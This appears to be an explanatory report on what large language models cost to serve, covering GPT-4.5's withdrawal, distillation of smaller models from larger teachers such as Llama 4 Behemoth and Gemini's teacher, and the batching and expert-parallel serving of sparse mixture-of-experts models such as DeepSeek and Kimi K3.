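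Both prices were also far above the theoretical cost of a full batch. Even if spreading GPT-4.5 over many servers had raised its cost to 50 times that minimum, a million output tokens would have cost about $17. Most of the $150 must have come from batches that were far from full, a markup, or both.

The assumption about GPT-4o is reasonable but not the only possibility. An eight-H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with 200 billion parameters, Erdil's estimate, would need 200 gigabytes at one byte per parameter or 400 at two, which leaves space for the KV cache. But at one byte per parameter, the model could also have fit on four H100s, and Lockwood's method would then give 60 GPUs for GPT-4.5.

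The inference also has a gap, because a higher cost per token can come from slower generation as well as from more chips. A model that runs at half the speed with the same batch size ties up each chip for twice as long per token. Lambert found GPT-4.5 noticeably slower, and if it ran at half the speed of GPT-4o, 60 GPUs would account for the whole fifteenfold difference.

Lockwood's figure can also be checked without prices, using estimates of the model's size. Lambert guessed 5 to 7 trillion total parameters from the amount of training compute. Outside experts cited in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) thought it had 4 or 5 trillion, and Vladimir Nesov estimated about 7 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 50 to 88 H100s. A copy on 120 GPUs would have had a few terabytes left for the KV cache, which is sensible, so Lockwood's figure is probably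 right to within a factor of two.

### What an idle copy costs

A model that needs 120 GPUs occupies all of them even when it has only one user, because unloading it between requests would make the next customer wait. Nesov made this point in reply to people who thought OpenAI could have charged more. With too few users, the company pays for GPUs that are mostly idle, and no reasonable price per token would cover their cost.

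At $2 per GPU-hour, 120 GPUs cost $240 an hour, or about $2.1 million a year. Nesov estimated that the 96 H200s needed to hold the model would cost about $6 million to buy, which is a similar $2 million a year when spread over three years.

The cost per token falls quickly as the number of users grows. If each user receives 20 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a model of this size, the rent is as follows.

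| People receiving replies at once | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3,333 |
| 22 | $152 |
| 100 | $33 |
| 300 | $11 |

At OpenAI's price of $150 per million output tokens, about 22 simultaneous users around the clock would have covered the rent for one copy of the model, even without counting what they paid for input. About 880 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions would also have covered it. A real service needs spare copies for breakdowns and busy hours, but ten copies would still have cost only $21 million a year. A large lab can easily afford to host a model that few people use, so the forum user's proposal to keep a few machines on standby was reasonable.

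The scarcity of chips mattered more than the cost of renting them. Lockwood estimates that each copy of GPT-4.5 used chips that could have run 15 copies of GPT-4o. Developers paid 15 times as much per output token for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI would have earned about the same from those chips with either model if it could keep them equally busy. ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, so each extra reply from GPT-4.5 used scarce GPUs and brought in no extra revenue. That explains why OpenAI kept the model from Plus subscribers at launch and later restricted it to Pro, but not why it withdrew the model from developers first. Perhaps too few developers used it to fill the batches, but OpenAI has not published usage figures.

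### Cost, quality or hardware

OpenAI gave cost as a reason for the withdrawal, and Altman's remarks in February and August 2025 are consistent with that. But customers will pay high prices for a model they can't replace, and developers could easily replace GPT-4.5 for much of what they wanted. GPT-4.1 was better at fixing software, and its output cost about a nineteenth as much.

GPT-4.5 also looked weak next to reasoning models, which were new and improving fast. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant to call it GPT-5 but that it never showed a large enough improvement. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. He said in an interview, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), that GPT-4.5 had improved as much as the company had predicted from earlier models. Bob McGrew, who had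 previously held Chen's job, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that making the basic model bigger was not the best use of computing power at that point, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems.

Reasoning models were not necessarily cheaper to use than GPT-4.5. At Erdil's ratio of ten hidden tokens for every visible one, o1's price of $60 per million tokens becomes $660 per million visible tokens, over four times GPT-4.5's price, though o1 was much better at mathematics. Low scores alone would not have led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.5 either, since GPT-4o scored lower on every test in the table above and stayed on sale. The problem was that GPT-4.5 was very expensive and customers could often get equally good results elsewhere. This makes it an imperfect precedent for a sealed teacher, because it was OpenAI's largest model but not its most capable.

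Nesov put more weight on the hardware. An H100 server links only eight chips closely, so a model spread over a dozen or more servers has to send much of its data over slower connections. Nesov thought this was probably why GPT-4.5 was slow and expensive. Newer systems link 72 chips and can hold a model of its size in one rack, and he expected them to remove much of the problem. Lambert likewise wrote at launch that OpenAI had gone a little beyond what the machines of the time could serve.

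If that was the main obstacle, OpenAI could have brought the model back once it had the new machines. Nesov at first read the April notice as a sign that it would, by selling a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 as GPT-5. When GPT-5 came out that August, he thought this was still possible but that GPT-5 was more likely a smaller model, and he later guessed that it had fewer than a trillion parameters. OpenAI never returned GPT-4.5 to the API, though by the time it had plenty of suitable hardware, the model was old and still not a reasoning model.

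The three explanations overlap, since unsuitable hardware raises the cost and a high cost matters more when a rival is nearly as good. Poor value for money best explains the withdrawal. Unsuitable hardware explains a good part of that poor value, which would mean the pressure against very large models was partly temporary. Anthropic later found buyers for a large and expensive model, Claude Fable 5.

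### Whether GPT-4.5 taught later models

OpenAI has not said that it used GPT-4.5 to train any later model. Its launch post describes the reverse, using data from smaller models to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI also predicted in the post that models like GPT-4.5 would become "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning, and Chen told Kantrowitz that the company could use GPT-4.5's knowledge in future reasoning models. In April, OpenAI promised to carry the model's creativity, humour and writing quality into later models. Distillation would be an obvious way to do that, but OpenAI did not mention it.

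Lambert wrote that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models, and thought it likely that the then-current version of GPT-4o had learned from it. His evidence was indirect. GPT-4.5's knowledge stopped in 2023, so OpenAI had probably finished it long before the release, and labs commonly distil from their strongest model. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1 may also have learned from GPT-4.5. It came close to GPT-4.5 on several tests at a small fraction of the price, which could be due to distillation or to better data and training methods.

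## Gemini Flash and Llama 4: small models trained by larger ones

Google and Meta have been more open than OpenAI about using large models to train small ones. Google has said that it distils the smaller Gemini models, called Flash. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters, as the teacher of a much smaller model that it released the same day. Google sold the most capable Gemini model of the time alongside its Flash models, while Meta never released Behemoth.

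### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Given a passage, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more likely. In distillation, the student model's parameters are adjusted to move its probabilities towards those a teacher model assigns for the same passage.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a loss that combines the two methods. Leaving out two refinements, it is

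loss = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × L_teacher

Suppose that a vocabulary has only three words, tea, coffee and sand. The passage so far is "She drank a cup of", and the next word is tea. The two parts of the loss are then

L_text = −ln q(tea)

L_teacher = −[p(tea) × ln q(tea) + p(coffee) × ln q(coffee) + p(sand) × ln q(sand)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the probability that the student gives to a word
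- p is the probability that the teacher gives to it
- ln is the natural logarithm
- λ is the weight on the teacher, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (the teacher's probabilities alone)

L_text falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. L_teacher is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It has a term for every token in the vocabulary, and real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens.

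If the student gives tea, coffee and sand probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the teacher gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, then L_text is 0.69 and L_teacher is 1.04. With λ at one half, the loss is 0.87. The computer reduces the loss by changing the scores from which the student calculates its probabilities. The push on each word's score is the word's target probability minus the student's probability for it.

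| Next word | Student | Teacher | Push in ordinary training | Push towards the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| coffee | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| sand | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

Ordinary training makes both "coffee" and "sand" less likely here, because neither was the next word. The student would need to read other passages to learn that people also drink coffee. The teacher's probabilities already contain that information, so the student can learn it from a single example. Researchers still disagree about how much of distillation's benefit comes from this extra information and how much comes from other effects, such as less noise in training.

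One of the refinements is a temperature, τ. The computer divides both models' scores by τ before turning them into probabilities, and multiplies L_teacher by τ². A temperature of 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to about 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, which gives the unlikely words more influence. The other refinement is a small extra term that keeps training stable. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students with τ at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also found that setting λ to 1, which ignores the actual next word, worked about as well as the best mixture.

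### Four ways to use a teacher

The simplest method is to have the teacher generate text and train the student on it as if a person had written it. This requires no access to the teacher's internal workings, so even a rival can do it with text bought through an API. But the text includes only the token the teacher generated at each step, not how likely the alternatives were. The teacher also has to generate the text one token at a time, and a lab may discard much of it. For programming tasks, labs often generate several solutions and keep only those that pass a test.

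When the student learns from probabilities instead, the teacher can process existing text, which is much faster than generating it. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full set of probabilities as a richer signal than the teacher's text alone. A lab can calculate the probabilities in advance and store them, but the files may be enormous.

In codistillation, a lab trains a larger teacher model and a smaller student model at the same time on the same text. The teacher has to predict every token for its own training, so the student can learn from those predictions with little extra computation. But early in training, the teacher's predictions are still poor.

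A lab can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher grades it by calculating how likely it would have been to choose each token. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which may never appear in text written by people or by the teacher. The student's writing changes as it learns, so the lab can't prepare the grades in advance and has to keep the teacher running throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* used stored text for its experiments, partly because on-policy training would have needed substantially more computing power at each step.

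### What Google discloses about Flash

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that the company distils models of "Flash size and below", as it did in the Gemini 1.5 series. The smaller models learn from the probabilities produced by a larger teacher model. Google stores these probabilities for only k tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary.

Storing the full predictions for a trillion tokens of text would take 400 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability. Keeping only 100 tokens at each position would take 0.6 petabytes, assuming six bytes for each token and its probability. These numbers are illustrative, since Google does not give the value of k. Google acknowledged that even the short form multiplies its storage needs by k, but considered this worthwhile because distillation significantly improved its smaller models,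 giving it good models that cost less to serve.

Google's small models have also improved about as fast as its large ones. On LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than 1.5 Pro. Distillation probably helped Flash keep up, but Google also improved the training data and used more reinforcement learning for the whole family. It did not publish a version of Flash trained without distillation for comparison.

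The report does not name the teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious candidate, but Google could have used a larger model that it never released. If the teacher was Pro, Google sold it alongside Flash rather than keeping it private.

Google gives more detail about which model each later Flash model was built on than about how it was trained. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) says that 3 Flash was built on the "Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation". This could mean that Google used Pro to train Flash, or only that the two share training methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 3 Flash as the foundation of 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's pages for the next three models, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, each list the previous Flash model as the base.

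Google first mentioned Gemini 4 publicly when it launched 3.6 Flash in July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates 3.8 Flash September 2 and Gemini 4 Argon October 13. Whether Gemini 4 helped train the last Flash models cannot be determined from the order of release, because a lab can use a teacher model long before selling it. Google describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a derivative, but it is unclear from the descriptions of Gemini 3 Flash and its successors whether they are derivatives too.

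### Behemoth and its students

Meta described three models in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), and let people download the weights of the two smaller ones, Scout and Maverick.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | Still in training |

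Behemoth used 17 times as many parameters per token as Maverick, so each token took about 17 times as much arithmetic. Maverick could run on one server with eight H100s. At one byte per parameter, Behemoth's weights alone would have filled 25 H100s, or more than three servers. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

Meta credited Behemoth with improving both smaller models but described the method only for Maverick. Meta codistilled Maverick from Behemoth during pretraining, using a loss that changed the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token (λ in the formula above) as training went on. For some training text that Behemoth had not already processed, Meta ran Behemoth separately to get its predictions.

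Codistillation made sense because Behemoth was so much larger than its student. Training Maverick on one token takes about 6 × 17 billion operations, or roughly 100 billion. Running Behemoth to get its predictions for the same token takes 2 × 288 billion, or nearly 580 billion. If Meta had run Behemoth separately on all of Maverick's training text, getting the predictions would have taken more than five times as much computation as training Maverick. Instead, Behemoth's own training produced most of the predictions as a by-product.

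Training the teacher, Behemoth, cost even more. Meta's training data was more than 30 trillion tokens, and Behemoth ran on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would have required about 5.2×10^25 operations, or 48 days on those GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $74 million, not counting failed runs or later stages of training.

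Those later stages were difficult. Meta had to remove 95% of the instruction-following examples for Behemoth, compared with about half for smaller models, and it rebuilt its reinforcement learning software. A lab that only wants a teacher for pretraining can skip much of this work, since the student needs only good predictions from it.

Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from distillation but gave no results for a Maverick trained without it. Maverick did well at first on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but The Decoder reported that Meta had submitted a version tuned for that test instead of the one it released. Llama 4 shows that a large company found distillation worth using, but it is weak evidence of how much a student model gains from it.

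### Meta's abandonment of Behemoth

In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reported that sources had told The New York Times that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results, and that testing stopped when the company set up a new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

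By the end of August, the Financial Times reported in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* that Meta was no longer actively working on releasing Behemoth to the public. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* likewise cited a New York Times report that the new team was scrapping the model and starting again. Some later articles are less definite, and in April 2026 The Next Web (2026) still described the release as repeatedly postponed. The Financial Times account is more reliable, and Meta did not go on to release Behemoth.

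Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, used some code and datasets from the Llama 4 project, according to people quoted in *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026). They did not say that Behemoth itself helped train it.

Behemoth is the clearest public example of a lab deploying the students and not the teacher. Meta had intended to release Behemoth too, but reportedly dropped it because it performed poorly, not because of serving costs. Cost may still have raised the standard Behemoth had to meet, since few customers would pay for a model 17 times as demanding as Maverick unless it was clearly better. Meta also lost little revenue by dropping a disappointing model, whereas a lab that withheld its best model would give up a product people wanted.

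### When a teacher is worth its cost

A lab could instead use the computing power that a teacher needs to train the small model for longer. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared these options in a large set of controlled experiments. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one group of experiments, they used six teachers of different sizes to train students of many sizes. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and the amount of text they had learned from. The formula they fitted to the results predicted a student's loss to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used in the fit.

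Their accounting of the cost, simplified here for large models, has three parts:

total operations = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they learn from. The first part is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher.

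When a lab had to train the teacher too and wanted only one student, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation for the same total computing power. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces the better student as long as the computing power used to train the student stays below a certain level, which is higher for larger students. Above that level, ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough text can learn everything its size allows without a teacher.

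The number of students matters because they can share the work of running the teacher. Suppose a lab's teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and learned from 20 trillion tokens. Each student has 100 billion active parameters, and all the students learn from the same 15 trillion tokens. The lab stores the teacher's probabilities for those tokens, so it has to run the teacher over them only once.

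| Number of students | Teacher's training, per student | Running the teacher, per student | Student's own training | Total per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 9 | 159 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 16.5 |

*Units of 10^24 operations.*

The lab spends 94% of its computing power on the teacher if it trains one student, and less than half if it trains twenty. Few labs would want twenty students of the same size, but labs sell several sizes at once and replace them every few months. A lab that also uses the teacher for its own research, or sells access to it, has other reasons to train it. Sealing the teacher would stop the lab from selling access but not from using it for research.

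The comparison with ordinary training is also less clear-cut when good text is scarce. A lab would need 265 trillion tokens to spend 159×10^24 operations training a single 100-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times as much text as Meta assembled for Llama 4. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation did better when text was limited, because the student learned more from each token. A lab that is running out of text may therefore find a teacher worthwhile even when the compute comparison alone favours ordinary training.

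These results measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and the largest model in the study was tiny by 2026 standards. The formula does not cover the use of a teacher after pretraining, when it writes solutions to hard problems or judges the student's work. A lab may get much of a strong teacher's value at that stage.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and length of training affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text, as measured by its loss. A small model trained on a great deal of text could therefore teach as well as a large one with the same loss, and would take less compute to run. When the researchers counted all the compute involved, the best teacher was only slightly larger than its student.

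Improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As a teacher gets better, its predictions become harder for a weak student to imitate, until the student no longer benefits. The gap depends on both the student's size and how much text it learns from.

Research from 2026 reports similar findings. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites experiments by Lu and Liu in which small or barely trained teachers improved students larger than themselves, while the gains from stronger teachers levelled off or reversed. The paper describes a similar limit when the teacher grades the student's own writing, so the limit applies to more than stored text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 as signs that companies may use older models or models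 from another family to teach new ones.

This is a mixed result for a sealed teacher. A lab can't assume that a small derivative will learn most of what a far stronger teacher can do, so it might have to deploy fairly large derivatives, which are expensive to serve. If an older or weaker model works just as well as a teacher during pretraining, there is less to gain from using the lab's best model at that stage. The best model would be more useful for judging answers and writing solutions that no weaker model could produce.

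### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic may have deliberately used a larger model to improve a smaller one. It sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but never released the larger Claude 3.5 Opus. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. According to them, Anthropic kept Opus for internal use, generating training text and helping to score answers for an improved version of Sonnet. They wrote that Sonnet became much better while costing about the same to run, so selling Opus as well made no economic sense.

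If this was true, a lab had kept its most capable model to itself and sold only a derivative because of serving costs. But Patel and colleagues named no source, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon contradicted the claim. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", and dismissed rumours that it had. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, took this as a denial that Opus had written training text for Sonnet. Amodei's statement also contradicts Erdil's guess that Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from a larger model.

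The two statements may not be about the same model, though. Anthropic released the original 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an updated version, under the same name, that October. The SemiAnalysis claim concerns the update. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. That fits the original much better, so he may have been telling the truth about the original without addressing the update.

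Anthropic's later figures suggest that the small improvement in the update many people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet came from later training rather than pretraining, as SemiAnalysis said. But Anthropic could have achieved that improvement with or without Opus, so the figures don't show which of the two accounts is correct.

Amodei had an interest in the denial, because his essay argued that Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and a larger teacher would have made that figure misleading. He was also in a position to know, and a reader would naturally take "in any way" to cover both versions. He did not say why Anthropic had not released Opus, but he wrote that AI companies sometimes use spare chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or need more than one attempt. That would be a simpler explanation than a secret teacher. The SemiAnalysis account remains possible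 for the October version, but it is too uncertain to count as a case of a lab holding back a strong model because of serving costs.

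## DeepSeek and Kimi: models that use a fraction of their parameters

A lab can make a model larger without making each token much more expensive by dividing the model into many parts and using only a few of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and a model that uses it is called a sparse model. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their sparse models and much of the engineering behind them, so outsiders can work out what these models cost to run with far less guesswork than for GPT-4.5.

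### The router and the experts

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A second block, which holds most of the layer's parameters, then processes each token separately. A dense model uses all of this block for every token. A sparse model replaces the block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

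The router is a small set of parameters that gives every expert a score for the current token. In the standard design, which *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) sets out, the router selects the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs using weights that add up to one. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and K is 2. The router selects the first two and turns their scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so

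output = 0.73 × (output of expert 1) + 0.27 × (output of expert 2)

The chips do no arithmetic for the other two experts. The next layer has its own router and experts, so the selection starts again. The division of work between experts develops during training, and nobody assigns them subjects.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, so each token uses less than 4% of the model. The model has 93 layers, 92 of which contain experts. Each of those 92 layers has 896 experts, from which the router selects 16 for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token.

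According to the dimensions on the card, each expert of this type consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. The model has 82,432 such experts, which together hold about 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. A token passes through 1,472 of them, or 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses. Some early descriptions put K3's active parameters at about 50 billion, which roughly matches the selected experts alone.

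The amount of arithmetic a model does depends on its active parameters, but it needs enough memory to hold all its parameters. The table compares K3 with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B and with a hypothetical dense model of K3's size. The costs are the theoretical minimum on H100 chips at $2 an hour.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 | Dense model of K3's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |
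| Operations per token | 810 billion | 208 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| Memory for the weights | 405 GB (8-bit) | 1,560 GB (4-bit) | 1,560 GB (4-bit) |
| Minimum cost per million tokens | $0.22 | $0.06 | $1.56 |

K3 needs about a quarter of Llama's arithmetic but nearly four times its memory. It barely fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The hosting company GMI Cloud says Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips for a production service.

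Sparsity does not shrink the KV cache, which is part of the attention mechanism, so both labs have reduced the cache by other means. K3 replaces the usual growing cache with a fixed-size record in 69 of its layers. This saves less memory in practice than in theory. Operators store copies of the record at intervals so that later requests with the same text can reuse them, and the copies add up as a conversation gets longer (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

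### Why a sparse model needs more users

Batching saves less for a sparse model, because different requests use different experts. If K3's routers spread tokens evenly and at random, a batch would use the model's experts as follows.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts the chips must read | Requests sharing each expert they read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 84% | 2.1 |
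| 300 | over 99% | 5.4 |
| 4,500 | 100% | 80 |

With 100 requests, the chips have to read most of the model, yet only about two requests share the cost of reading each expert. A batch of 300, which is enough for a dense model stored at one byte per parameter, is still far too small. Once a batch uses every expert, the best size is

best batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × M) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

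This formula differs from the one for a dense model only in its last factor, which is 27 for K3. With K3's 4-bit weights on H100s, the formula gives a batch of about 4,500 requests.

An operator with few customers therefore pays a lot per token. The vLLM developers ran K3 for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It generated 118 tokens per second, or 370 when a small model drafted tokens for it to check. Even at $2 per chip-hour, a low price for those chips, the rent comes to $75 per million tokens at the lower speed and $24 at the higher. Moonshot charges $15 per million, so it would need a handful of simultaneous users to cover the rent, while a company charging $1 would need dozens.

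The larger batch is mainly a problem for a hospital or a small business that wants to run its own copy.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

DeepSeek fills such batches by spreading the experts over many servers, a method called expert parallelism. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the company's account, gives two reasons for doing this. Pooling requests from many chips makes the batch larger, which uses the chips' arithmetic units better. Each chip also holds only a few experts, so it reads less from memory at each step.

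The account covers V3 and R1, two models with the same design. Each has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and 256 experts in most layers. To write replies, DeepSeek ran each copy of the model on 18 servers with 144 chips in total. Each chip held two experts per layer plus a shared one, which gave 288 places per layer, enough for all 256 experts and 32 duplicates of the busiest ones. For reading prompts, where batches fill easily, DeepSeek used only four servers per copy.

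For each token, a layer then works like this:

1. The chip that stores the conversation's KV cache carries out attention.
2. The router selects the experts.
3. The chip sends the token's data, a list of several thousand numbers, to every chip that holds one of those experts.
4. Those chips do their part of the arithmetic and send back the results.
5. The first chip combines the results and starts the next layer.

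K3 shortens each token's list to 3,584 numbers before sending it to 16 experts. If each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, each token requires moving up to 172 kilobytes per layer, or about 16 megabytes across the whole model. Much of this data has to travel between servers, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that the links between servers are much slower than the ones inside a server.

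Operators can hide some but not all of the delay by splitting a batch in two, so that the chips calculate for one half while data for the other half is in transit. The vLLM developers warn that spreading K3's experts widely can limit the speed each user gets, while splitting the model over a few tightly linked chips is faster for each user but serves fewer people. If a batch mostly needs experts on a few chips, the other chips sit idle, according to a vLLM post on serving DeepSeek's models. Duplicating popular experts reduces this waste but uses more memory.

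### A day of DeepSeek's traffic

DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of real use of its website, app and API, from noon on February 27, 2025 to noon on February 28, Beijing time. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links for the Chinese market.

| | |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion were already in a stored cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
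| Servers in use | 227 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Input tokens per second, per server | about 73,700 |
| Output tokens per second, per server | about 14,800 |
| Speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Chip rent at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 |

At those speeds, the day's output would need about 131 servers and the input about 95, which together match the reported average. Each reply was generated at 21 tokens per second, so DeepSeek was generating more than 90,000 replies at once, easily enough to fill its batches.

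At the assumed rent, a server costs $16 an hour and generates 53 million tokens an hour, so a million output tokens cost about 30 cents. That is close to Erdil's estimate of 27 cents for Llama 3 70B, a dense model with about a tenth of DeepSeek's total parameters. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because Llama would run about five times faster for each user in that estimate. But DeepSeek's figure comes from live traffic, in which each new token followed almost 5,000 earlier ones on average.

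Outsiders have come close to the same efficiency. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s. The higher number is partly due to an easier test, since the prompts were only 2,000 tokens long and the H100 has faster links.

The revenue figure made the news when DeepSeek published it on March 1, 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* recounts. The 545% is profit divided by cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of about 85% (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving).

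DeepSeek did not earn that much. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* explains that the revenue figure assumes every token sold at R1's price. V3 cost about half as much, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and the website and app were free. The company has not published the share of tokens that customers paid for. To cover the chip rent, it needed to sell about 15% of all its tokens at R1's price or 31% at V3's. The rent figure also leaves out the cost of staff, research and training, and it counts servers only while they were serving users. DeepSeek moved servers to research at night, but a company with no other use for its chips would have to pay for the idle hours too.

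Even so, the 30-cent figure matters more, and it does not depend on who paid. A model with 671 billion parameters cost less than a dollar per million tokens to run on two-year-old chips.

### DeepSeek V4 and its replacement

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, came out in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek later introduced separate peak and off-peak prices, and in September it replaced V4-Pro with a smaller model, V4.1-Flash. Where the table gives two prices, the first is off-peak.

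| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| V4-Pro, just before its replacement | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $0.66 / $1.32 | $1.98 / $3.96 |
| V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion (8 billion for input) | $0.15 / $0.30 | $0.60 / $1.20 |
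| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $3.00 | $15.00 |

The April prices come from Apidog, which makes developer tools. The later V4-Pro prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, and the V4.1-Flash prices come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026).

DeepSeek (2026) announced that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed in several outside tests. From September 14, it sent all requests for V4-Pro to the smaller model "until V4.1-Pro launches". By mid-November, DeepSeek's list of releases (2026) did not include V4.1-Pro.

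V4.1-Flash uses about a third as many active parameters per output token as V4-Pro, and its off-peak output price is also about a third of V4-Pro's. The total number of parameters fell by a similar factor, so the price does not show whether arithmetic or memory mattered more. Capacity was probably also a concern, because DeepSeek had allowed each customer only 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 to the smaller V4-Flash.

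OpenAI similarly replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1, but V4-Pro was replaced by a better small model even though it had cost only a few dollars per million tokens.

V4.1-Flash also shows that sparse models can be fast. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* measured an October update at 230 tokens per second, about ten times the speed DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1. Sparse models can also run on non-NVIDIA chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

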